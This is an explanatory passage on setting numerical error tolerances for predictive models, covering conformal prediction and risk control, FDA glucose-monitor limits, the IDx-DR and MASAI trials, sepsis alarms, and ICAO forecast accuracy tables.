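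The method can also add a margin only above the forecast. The town with the flood wall wanted at most 1 forecast in 200 to be too low by more than 50 centimetres. It can rank past forecasts by how far the river rose above them and use that ranking to set the margin. A rate of 1 in 200 requires at least 199 past forecasts, and with exactly 199 the margin is the largest of those excesses. If that margin is 80 centimetres, the town has no assurance that the model meets its 50-centimetre limit. It could still evacuate whenever the forecast comes within 80 centimetres of the top of the wall, but it would have more needless evacuations than with a 50-centimetre margin.

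### One calibration set or the average of many

The 90% guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the town might have collected. The town has only one, and if it contains unusually few large errors, the ranges will be too narrow for as long as the town uses that set.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a formula for how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. By that formula, about 6% of calibration sets with 99 errors would lead to long-run coverage below 85%. With 1,000 errors, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

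The town may prefer to be 95% sure that its own ranges have at least 90% coverage. It must then use the 95th smallest of its 99 errors instead of the 90th, so its ranges will usually be wider. This guarantee holds with high probability over the calibration data, and it suits an organisation that adjusts a model once and uses it for years. It also includes the required confidence, which is the fifth part of a complete tolerance and is missing from a guarantee on average.

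### Lowering the threshold: missed tumour pixels

Some errors are a matter of degree. For example, software that outlines polyps (growths in the bowel that can become cancerous) on colonoscopy images might find 80% of a polyp's pixels and miss the rest. PraNet, a model that researchers often use for this task, gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the software flags every pixel whose probability is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can reduce the share of polyp pixels that the software misses, but never increase it. Suppose a hospital wants that share to be at most 10%, averaged over images.

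Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to errors of this kind. Their rule uses the highest threshold at which

n / (n + 1) × average missed share + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 10%

where n is the number of calibration images. The second term has the same effect as adding one imaginary image on which the software misses the whole polyp. With 1,000 images, the average missed share on the calibration set may be at most 9.91%. The rule needs a minimum number of images, which *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) derives. It is 9 for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

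Conformal risk control guarantees the limit only on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues randomly split 1,781 polyp images into 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. The missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the repetitions exceeded the 10% limit. Some of that variation comes from the choice of test images, but a hospital that calibrates once could easily exceed its limit.

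Risk-controlling prediction sets, which Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, offer more protection. The user chooses the limit, α, and also δ, the acceptable chance that the calibration set leads to a threshold that breaks the limit. For each threshold, the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the true missed share. It then picks the highest threshold for which the bound is below α both there and at every lower threshold. The simplest version of the bound gives the condition

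average missed share + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) < α

With 1,000 images and a δ of 10%, the square root is about 3.4 percentage points. The two methods therefore allow different results on the same calibration images:

| Method | Guarantee for a 10% limit | Missed share allowed on 1,000 calibration images |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Holds on average over calibration sets | 9.9% |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, simplest bound | Holds for at least 90% of calibration sets | 6.6% |

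With 99 images the margin would be 10.8 points, so no threshold could pass. Bates and colleagues recommend more precise bounds, which usually need a smaller margin. They suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for a 10% limit, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%.

In their own polyp experiment, the researchers also changed the error measure. If an image contains one large polyp and one small one, software can miss the small one entirely and still find more than 90% of the polyp pixels. They therefore calculated the share of pixels missed in each polyp before averaging. The method kept the error at the chosen level, and the flagged area was on average about as large as the polyps.

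Both methods need an error measure that never rises as the threshold falls. The share of flagged pixels that are healthy does not qualify, because it can rise or fall as the threshold falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for such measures, the error under their rule can exceed the limit by almost any amount. The danger may be smaller in practice. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) reports an experiment that limited this share on polyp images, with 500 images for calibration. The ordinary rule and a variant gave almost identical results, and the paper describes this particular measure as smooth and well behaved.

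### Letting the model abstain

Bates and colleagues also apply their method to software that decides which of two cases ranks higher and abstains when it is unsure. The method makes the software abstain as rarely as possible while keeping the share of wrong rankings below a limit. They calculate this share out of all pairs, including those on which the software abstained.

That choice of denominator can hide a high error rate. Suppose software examines 1,000 skin lesions, answers for 200 and gets 40 of those wrong. It is wrong on 4% of all lesions but in 20% of its answers, and a doctor who acts on those answers needs to know the second figure. The two methods do not automatically control the error rate among answered cases, because that rate does not always fall steadily as the software abstains more often.

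An organisation that allows a model to abstain should set a limit on the error rate among the cases the model answers, and test directly on new cases whether the model stays within it. It should also limit how many cases the model may refer to staff, based on how many they can examine.

### Groups that the guarantee does not protect

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the ranges always contain the true value for group A and never for group B, coverage is exactly 90%. Ideally, each person would have a 90% chance of a correct range, but Angelopoulos and Bates explain that no method can guarantee this in general.

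A milder version of the same problem can occur in predictions about real patients. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers predicted a quantity measured in days, with a target of 95% coverage. They divided the cases into five equal groups by difficulty. A standard conformal method covered between 96.2% and 99.7% of cases in the four easier groups but only 81.7% in the hardest. Its average stayed close to the target because the higher coverage in the easier groups offset the shortfall in the hardest.

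The researchers then tried a hybrid method that gave uncertain cases wider ranges. Coverage in the hardest group rose to 90.9%, still about four points short of the target. The ranges averaged about 16 days, 2% narrower than with the standard method, so the improvement came from distributing the width better across cases.

If an organisation knows in advance which groups matter, it can calibrate separately for each one, but each group then needs enough cases of its own. The hospital had only 10 sepsis patients on immune-suppressing drugs. To guarantee them 90% sensitivity, even just on average, it would have to set a threshold that caught all ten. Ten cases would be too few for 95% sensitivity, which the hospital could guarantee only by sounding the alarm for every patient on these drugs.

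The outcome can also define a group. If no more than 5% of patients have sepsis, an alarm that never sounds would meet a 5% limit on overall errors. To limit the share of sepsis cases the alarm misses, the hospital has to calibrate it on patients who had sepsis.

### A second limit, on usefulness

Software that flags every pixel of every image never misses a polyp. It satisfies any limit on missed pixels but is useless in practice, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Risk Control*, a paper about risk control under outcome feedback. A tolerance for an adjusted model therefore needs a second limit on how broad its answers may be. Depending on the use, this could apply to the width of a range, the share of healthy tissue flagged or the number of abstentions.

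Coverage is a poor measure of a forecasting model's skill. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, Mariya (2026) added 90% ranges to temperature forecasts from a small AI model, calibrating them on forecasts from 2017 and 2018 and testing them on 1,086 daily forecasts from 2019 to 2021. Ten days ahead, coverage was still close to 90%, even though the model was less accurate than the average temperature for the place and date, with a root mean square error of 2.67°C against 2.45°C.

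Ranges with the same coverage can also differ in width. Mariya tested both a single width for the whole globe and a separate width for each of 2,048 grid cells. Suppose a service makes equal numbers of forecasts for a coastal town, where a 90% range has to be 2°C wide, and an inland town, where it has to be 8°C wide. Separate widths would average 5°C. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single width would have to be about 6.2°C to reach 90% coverage overall, and it would cover almost every coastal temperature but only 80% of the inland ones. Both versions would meet a requirement for 90% overall coverage, but a user who needed ranges no wider than 5.5°C on average could accept only the separate widths.

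An average width doesn't show whether the ranges are wider for harder cases. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026), a study of 631 hospital admissions, points out that standard conformal methods give straightforward and highly ambiguous patients the same safety margin. Angelopoulos and Bates describe one remedy, which is to divide each calibration error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty before sorting. The ranges then widen when the model is unsure, and the guarantee on the average error rate still holds.

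Adjustment can also make ranges narrower. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) tested several models that predict how measurements such as the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region, change over time. Three of the models fell short of 90% coverage until the researchers adjusted them. Two others had exceeded 90%, and adjustment narrowed their ranges and brought their coverage closer to 90%.

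A model that can't meet both limits needs more than a new threshold. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) retrained PraNet to account for the later adjustment. The retrained model wrongly flagged a 23% to 42% smaller share of healthy pixels on average, depending on the limit for missed pixels.

The width limit is useful in practice because staff can check it before the outcome is known. If tomorrow's river forecast covers a range of two metres, the town knows it can't rely on the forecast and can send people to watch the wall.

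### Adjusting to drift

Rivers and hospital populations change, so a margin that was wide enough last year may be too narrow now. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by changing the margin after every outcome. Their method keeps the target error rate fixed but adds a working rate, which it uses to calculate the next range:

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

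Here "miss" is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 if it contained it, and γ sets the size of each step. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, which usually makes the next range wider. A correct range raises the rate from 10% to 10.05%. Nine correct ranges therefore cancel out one miss, the ratio that a 10% error rate requires.

This method doesn't need exchangeable data. Gibbs and Candès prove that the observed error rate approaches the target over time, however the data change. With the settings above, the two rates differ by at most about 181/T after T forecasts. In the worst case, a town with one forecast a day would need almost 50 years to come within one percentage point of the target. A larger γ shortens the wait but makes the ranges vary more from day to day.

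They tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. A fixed version failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90% coverage. They show results for four stocks, chosen because the fixed version had clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined.

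*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over a stream of data. A system could reach 90% coverage by giving infinitely wide ranges on nine days out of ten and a wrong range on the tenth. Adaptive conformal inference produces infinite ranges when its working rate falls below zero, although with these settings that would take 23 misses in a row from the starting point. A limit on width is therefore as necessary here as it is with fixed margins. The organisation should also fix γ and the update formula before the acceptance test, as part of the system under test.

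In 2026, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues applied a version of the method to three leading AI weather models, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*. Each model produces many possible forecasts, from which they took a 90% range. The ranges for five-day forecasts from 2022 to 2024 were mostly too narrow. After adjustment, they contained the actual weather almost exactly 90% of the time on average. Coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days, far faster than the worst case. A standard score that penalises both misses and excess width hardly changed, so the adjustment did not make the ranges unreasonably wide.

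The original ranges were worse for extremes, which Asch and colleagues defined as temperatures or rainfall above the 95th percentile for the place and date. Adjustment helped on average but left room for improvement, especially for heavy rain. The guarantee also does not apply to extremes as a separate group. A flood service cares most about extreme days, so it should set a separate coverage limit for them.

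Misses can also cluster. In Mariya's experiment, the share of grid cells covered each day had roughly 3 to 10 times the variance it would have had if the cells had been independent. This happened with every method tested, including the adaptive ones, and misses also tended to persist from one day to the next. Daily coverage almost never fell below 80%, but a national service that warns hundreds of towns could still find many of its forecasts wrong at once, when emergency crews have the least capacity to spare. If that matters, its tolerance should limit the share of towns missed on any one day as well as the average over the year.

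## Tolerances in medical prediction

Several medical products have had to meet numerical limits that a regulator or a research team set before the decisive test. The limits differ in who chose them and why, and each leaves some errors uncontrolled.

### Glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor estimates blood sugar with a sensor under the skin. People with diabetes use the readings to decide how much insulin to take, and too much insulin can lower their blood sugar until they lose consciousness. In the United States, "integrated" monitors, which send readings to other devices such as insulin pumps, must meet the accuracy limits in FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). This document added section 862.1355 to the federal device rules.

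The manufacturer runs a clinical study that pairs each reading with a laboratory measurement of blood taken at the same time, which serves as the reference standard. It sorts the pairs by the monitor's reading, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and works out what share of readings were close to the blood value and what share were at least not far off. For adults, the limits are:

| Monitor reading | Close to the blood value | Share required | Not far off | Share required |
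|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Within 15 mg/dL | Over 85% | Within 40 mg/dL | Over 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Within 15% | Over 70% | Within 40% | Over 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Within 15% | Over 80% | Within 40% | Over 99% |

Across the whole range, over 87% of readings must also be within 20% of the blood value.

Each of these limits applies to the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound on the observed share, so an observed share just above the limit is not enough. A monitor with 87% of 1,000 independent low readings within 15 mg/dL would pass, because the bound would be about 85.1%.

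Independent readings are hard to get from a device that people wear for days. If the 1,000 readings came from 50 people, 20 from each, and readings from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, they would count as only about 208 independent readings and the monitor would fail. The rule does not specify how manufacturers should allow for this correlation.

The FDA does not explain in its order why the allowed error changes from a percentage to a fixed amount at low glucose. The likely reason is that a percentage would allow very little error there. At 50 mg/dL, 15% would be only 7.5 mg/dL, whereas the fixed limit allows 15 mg/dL, or 30%. However, the FDA requires a larger share of readings to stay within the limit in the low range than in the middle range. Errors at low glucose are more urgent because someone whose glucose is 55 needs sugar at once, and a reading of 110 could lead them to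 wait or even to take insulin.

However, the rule sorts pairs by what the monitor showed, so that reading of 110 would count in the middle group. Suppose a study has 10,000 readings in the middle group, and 80 of them came from people whose glucose was truly low. If all the others were within 40%, the bound would be just above 99% and the monitor would meet that limit. But if the study contained only 400 truly low blood values, the monitor would have missed a fifth of them. The limits for low readings work like a minimum positive predictive value, but the rule sets no minimum for sensitivity to low glucose. Manufacturers must state the rate of missed alerts on the label, but the FDA sets no maximum for it.

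The rule allows none of the worst errors, which are readings below 70 when the blood value is above 180 and readings above 180 when the blood value is below 70. Like any limit that allows no errors, this is easier to meet in a small study than in a large one. The FDA also limits errors about whether glucose is rising or falling, since someone whose glucose is falling fast needs a different response from someone whose glucose is rising. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in reverse.

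The FDA set these limits when it classified one company's device, the Dexcom G6 monitor. Dexcom applied in December 2017, and the FDA reviewed the company's data and issued the classification, with its requirements, in March 2018. The limits are fixed in advance for every later monitor, but they were probably influenced by what the G6 could do, so they partly reflect the best performance achievable at the time.

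The limits also apply only to the sensor. An automated insulin dosing system uses the readings to set the dose, which changes the glucose that the sensor measures next. The FDA's order separately lists the risk that a monitor may be too inaccurate for the dosing system that uses it. One product class under section 862.1355 covers monitors that may feed automated dosing, while another covers monitors for people who control their own treatment. Meeting the rule's limits therefore does not show that the insulin doses will be safe. The maker of the dosing system has to test what happens when the sensor makes errors that the rule permits, including several in a row in the same direction.

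### An eye test without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. The software IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, was meant to bring the examination to ordinary medical practices. Staff with four hours' training take four photographs, and it reports whether the patient has more than mild retinal disease. In 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result.

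The authorisation rested partly on a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They compare the results with preset minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the statistical test only required evidence, with a one-sided error of 2.5%, that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The planners used the higher minimums to calculate the sample size.

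IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After the statistical adjustments in the trial plan, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval, 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both results passed. But if the 85% threshold for sensitivity had applied to the lower confidence bound, as the glucose limits do, the system would have failed. To pass, it would have needed to detect about 179 of the 198 cases.

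The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, and several of the researchers had financial ties to the company. The researchers designed the study with advice from the FDA. They say the higher pair of figures reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol, but they do not derive those figures from the harm of a missed case. They cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same standard. Compared with those results, even a 75% minimum looks reasonable, although it would allow the software to clear one in four patients who had the disease.

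The test was much stricter than its limits. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the company until the data were final. Three graders at a specialist reading centre set the reference standard, using wider and better photographs than the software received. This difference in images helps explain why an almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory data set, where the graders saw only the images given to the software.

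The researchers could fully analyse the results of 819 of the 900 people who enrolled at ten practices. The reading centre could not grade 40 of the others. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, still above 75%. For another 33 patients, the software could not get a good enough image, and 10 of them had the disease. If these 10 count as missed, sensitivity is about 83%. A practice will miss such patients only if it sends them home instead of referring them to a specialist.

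The pass rule counted all misses equally, although some are far more dangerous than others. By the photographic standard, 38 patients had sight-threatening disease, and the software flagged 37 of them, so nearly all of its 25 misses were less severe cases. This is reassuring, but a system that missed severe and moderate cases equally often could have passed with the same number of misses.

The tolerance also covered only one group of diseases and one group of patients. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss or an earlier diagnosis of serious retinal disease. Eleven participants had a sign that can indicate glaucoma, another cause of blindness, and the software did not flag six of them. It was not designed to detect this sign, but a patient told that the test was negative may not realise that.

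Later evidence includes trials of competing products and studies of IDx-DR in routine use, in which clinicians have compared it with people reading images remotely and tried combining the two. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy* reports that one competitor, EyeArt, detected the presence and severity of the disease in 97% of the eyes it analysed. That figure is hard to compare with IDx-DR's because it is based on eyes instead of patients and excludes any eye without a usable image.

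### Breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which tested whether AI software could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

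The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Counting them also avoids a weakness of sensitivity, which a screening method can raise by finding growths that would never have made anyone ill. Finding those growths does not reduce interval cancers.

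The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading could lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. They explain this limit only by saying that they considered "the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". They also set a minimum detection rate for safety, to be checked after 80,000 women had enrolled. If the AI group's rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, they could stop the trial. This was lenient, since double reading was finding about 5 per 1,000. A rate of 4 per 1,000, a fifth lower, would have had a lower bound of about 3.4 and passed. The AI group's actual rate was 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 with double reading.

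Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results for 105,915 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the test.

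The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference as a reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the difference non-significant. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a plausible range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

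#### Was the margin strict enough?

A 20% increase on 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women is about 0.35 more per 1,000, or 35 per 100,000. For comparison, Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If all the cancers missed without a second reader later appeared as interval cancers, the margin would allow the new method to lose about 80% of the second reader's benefit. Some of those cancers would take more than two years to appear, so even a method that lost all of the benefit might stay within the margin.

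Another way to judge the tolerance is to compare the permitted harm with the work saved. AI-supported reading needed about 92,000 fewer readings per 100,000 women, a reduction of 44%. Allowing up to 35 more interval cancers therefore means accepting at most one for every 2,600 readings saved, or about 52 hours of a radiologist's time at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Countries with a severe shortage of radiologists might accept that exchange, particularly if the alternative is to screen fewer women, but many of the women invited to screening probably would not. The published reasoning does not include this comparison.

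A stricter margin would have been very hard to test, however, because interval cancers are rare. If the two methods were equally good, a trial would need roughly 540,000 women for an 80% chance of passing with a 20% margin, and about 2 million with a 10% margin. Lång and colleagues calculated that 100,000 women would give at least 80% power, but the width of the final confidence interval implies that a method as good as double reading would have had only about a 1 in 4 chance of passing. The AI group passed because its observed rate of interval cancers was 12% lower than with double reading, and the same data would have failed a 15% margin.

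The 20% margin therefore looks too loose as a limit on acceptable harm, although the trial was large and the results were good. The other results are stronger evidence for the software than meeting the margin is. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was also higher with AI for invasive cancers, which makes it less likely that the gain came only from detecting harmless growths. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

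A programme outside Sweden would still have to check its own performance. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that the trial took place only in Sweden, used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and collected no data on race or ethnicity. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reports a British trial in which AI could raise detection by 10.4%, but a detection rate does not measure how many cancers appear between screenings.

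### Sepsis alarms

Unlike a mammogram, which is taken once on a fixed date, a sepsis alarm runs continuously for days. Its measured accuracy depends on which patients are monitored, how long before or after an alert sepsis can begin for the alert to count as correct, and whether cases doctors had already noticed are included. These choices can make the same software look adequate or useless.

The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis that the health-records company Epic developed and hundreds of hospitals used. Researchers at Michigan Medicine tested it on 38,455 hospital patients, of whom 2,552 developed sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis about 63% of the time. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that Epic's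 own information had put this figure at 76% to 83%.

Part of that gap came from how each evaluation defined sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, though he says Epic made no mistake in its analysis. A hospital that set a minimum of 75% without defining sepsis could have accepted the model on the company's evidence and rejected it on Michigan's.

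At the alert setting that the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, or 18% of the total, so staff would have had to assess about 8 patients to find one with sepsis. Even this figure overstates the benefit, because doctors were already treating many of the patients whom the model identified. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find one of them.

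#### Time window

In a separate evaluation of the first version of Epic's model, covering 145,885 hospital encounters, the measured accuracy depended heavily on the time window. When an alert at any time during the encounter counted as a detection, the model found 2,253 of 5,433 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 41%, and 31% of the encounters with an alert involved sepsis (the positive predictive value). With a six-hour window, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes, so in at least half of the cases the alert gave staff no advance notice.

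A longer window therefore makes an alarm look better without making it more useful. An alert two days before sepsis may be too early for a doctor to act on, and one that sounds after treatment has begun is too late. In the earlier example of a complete tolerance, only alerts between one and twelve hours before onset counted. A hospital could change that window, but should base it on how quickly its staff can examine a patient and start treatment.

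The number of alerts also varied between the two evaluations. Both used a threshold score of 6, but the model raised alerts for 18% of patients in Michigan and in 4.9% of encounters in the second study. Differences in the mix of patients probably explain much of the gap. A hospital that copies another's threshold cannot assume its nurses will get the same number of alerts.

#### Prevalence

When a condition is rare, an apparently accurate alarm can be impractical. *Researchers create AI model to predict sepsis in pediatric EDs* describes models for predicting sepsis in children at emergency departments, with a target sensitivity of 90%. Given one child with sepsis and one without, one model assigned the higher risk to the child with sepsis about 94% of the time. But because fewer than 1 in 200 of the children had sepsis, the model's positive predictive value was only 1.7%, meaning that about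 58 of every 59 alerts would be false. Such a score might still be useful for deciding which children a nurse should check again, but not for starting treatment.

Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a newer sepsis model at four large American health systems. The model ranked patients better than earlier models did, but its positive predictive value was low, it raised many alerts, and its performance varied widely between institutions. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a model from Duke University's health system on patients at another organisation's community emergency departments.

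#### The first authorised continuous monitor

In May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared TREWS, its sepsis monitor, which came out of research at Johns Hopkins University. The company says TREWS is the first continuous AI monitor for sepsis to receive this clearance. Medical Device Network reports a sensitivity of 82% in the study behind the clearance. The Michigan researchers measured only 33% for Epic's model, but a comparison would be fair only if both studies had used the same definition of sepsis, time window and kind of patient.

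The burden on staff also depends on which patients an alarm monitors. Suppose its sensitivity is 82% and its specificity, for illustration, is 90%. If it monitors all patients and 2% develop sepsis, about 14% of its alerts are real. If staff use it only for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, and 30% of them have it, about 78% of alerts are real. Other authorised sepsis tools require a doctor to suspect sepsis first, according to Healthcare Dive, so a limit set for one of those tools would be a poor guide for an alarm that monitors all patients.

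TREWS is also one of the few alarms with evidence about deaths. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. But clinicians' responses were not random. They may have responded faster on well-staffed wards or to patients with clearer symptoms, and those patients might have done better anyway. The finding supports using the alarm, but it is weaker evidence than a trial like MASAI, which assigned women to AI at random.

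A hospital should therefore add two limits to its sepsis tolerance. One would cap how many alerts staff receive in a shift. The other would require the alarm to find a minimum number of patients whom doctors were not already treating, since alerts about patients already in treatment do not help.

### Devices without a reported clinical study

Authorised medical AI products do not typically have both public limits and large trials. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of 903 devices on the FDA's list of AI products. About 56% of the records reported a clinical performance study, and about 24% stated explicitly that no study had been done. Fewer than a third of the reported clinical evaluations gave results by sex, and only about a quarter addressed age groups.

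A device without a published study may still be accurate. The manufacturer may have tested it on stored images or kept the results private, and some software does a narrow technical task that a laboratory test can check. But a hospital needs clinical results to check whether a device meets the hospital's own tolerance, and it needs separate results for older patients to know how the device performs in that group.

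The usual approval route helps explain the gap, because most moderate-risk devices reach the American market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the earlier device did not have to meet a numerical minimum, the newer one may not have to either. Glucose monitors use the same route, but section 862.1355 requires every new integrated monitor to meet the published limits, regardless of how earlier products performed. The FDA could write similar rules for other well-defined uses, such as detecting diabetic eye disease. Until it does, a hospital buying such a device should ask the manufacturer for the number of real cases in its test, the confidence bound and the results for each relevant patient group. If the answers are inadequate, the hospital should run its own test.

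## Tolerances in weather forecasting

Weather services learn within hours or days whether a forecast was right, so they collect test data much faster than hospitals do. Some have published numerical accuracy goals for decades. Most of these goals have no consequence attached, and a service that misses one usually keeps forecasting as before.

### The aviation accuracy table

Airlines use airport forecasts to decide how much fuel an aircraft should carry and whether it can expect to land at its destination. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, publishes a table of the "operationally desirable accuracy" of such forecasts. For each weather element, the table gives a range of acceptable error and the minimum share of forecasts that should fall within it. These rows come from ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2025):

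| Forecast | Element | Acceptable error | Minimum share within range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Wind direction | 20° | 80% |
| Airport | Wind speed | 5 knots | 80% |
| Airport | Visibility | 200 m up to 800 m; 30% from 800 m to 10 km | 80% |
| Airport | Cloud height | 100 feet up to 1,000 feet; 30% from 1,000 to 10,000 feet | 70% |
| Airport | Air temperature | 1°C | 70% |
| Landing (next two hours) | Wind speed | 5 knots | 90% |
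| Take-off | Air temperature | 1°C | 90% |
| Route | Location of significant weather | 100 km | 70% |

In a note to the table, ICAO says that if forecasts meet these figures, it does not consider their errors serious compared with navigational errors and other uncertainties of flying. Laboratory specialists made a similar argument about triglyceride tests. The table does not show how ICAO arrived at each figure.

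Suppose an airport's forecasters issue four forecasts a day for 30 days. To check wind speed, they would proceed as follows:

1. Compare the wind speed in each forecast with the measured speed at an hour chosen in advance, which gives 120 pairs.
2. Count the forecasts that were within 5 knots of the measurement. Suppose there are 99.
3. Divide 99 by 120, which gives 82.5%. The goal is 80%, so the month's forecasts meet it.

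The other 21 forecasts could be wrong by any amount. A forecast 6 knots too low counts the same as one 40 knots too low, although only the second is likely to surprise a pilot with a dangerous crosswind.

The table also doesn't specify a required confidence level. With 99 of 120 forecasts in range, the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound is only about 76%, so the forecasters could not claim with 95% confidence that they meet the 80% goal in the long run. They would need at least 104 in range. Even that assumes the forecasts are independent, but four forecasts from the same day often share the same error.

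Fog forecasts have a more serious weakness. *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget*, from the US National Weather Service, reports 46% accuracy and a 63% false alarm ratio in 2005 for forecasts of low cloud or poor visibility. If "accuracy" here means the share of such conditions that forecasters predicted, as it does for tornado warnings in the same document, they missed more than half.

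Suppose visibility is poor in 10 of the airport's 120 cases. At roughly those American rates, its forecasters would predict 5 of the 10 and raise about 8 false alarms. If every forecast except the 5 misses and 8 false alarms were within range, the month's score for visibility would be 89%, above the 80% goal. Forecasters who never predicted poor visibility could score 92%. An airline that cares about fog therefore needs separate limits on missed fog and false alarms.

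Errors in the measurements used to check a forecast can also distort the result. ICAO's companion table for measurements gives a desirable accuracy of 1°C for air temperature, the same as for forecasts. If a forecast is 0.5°C too high and the thermometer reads 0.8°C too low, the forecast will appear to be off by 1.3°C and count as a miss. An airport that wants to hold forecasters to 1°C should use a thermometer that is accurate to much less than 1°C.

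### Is the table binding?

The table was guidance before the 2025 reform of ICAO's weather rules and still is. It used to be Attachment B to Annex 3, the main international rules on weather services for aviation. The previous edition of that annex, ICAO's *Meteorological Service for International Air Navigation* (2018), described attachments as material that supplements the binding standards or guides their application.

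Amendment 82 restructured Annex 3 from 27 November 2025. ICAO (2026) traces the amendment to recommendations by its Meteorology Panel. The new edition, ICAO's *Meteorological Service for International Air Navigation* (2025), no longer has attachments. The table is now Attachment B to the separate *Procedures*, with the same figures.

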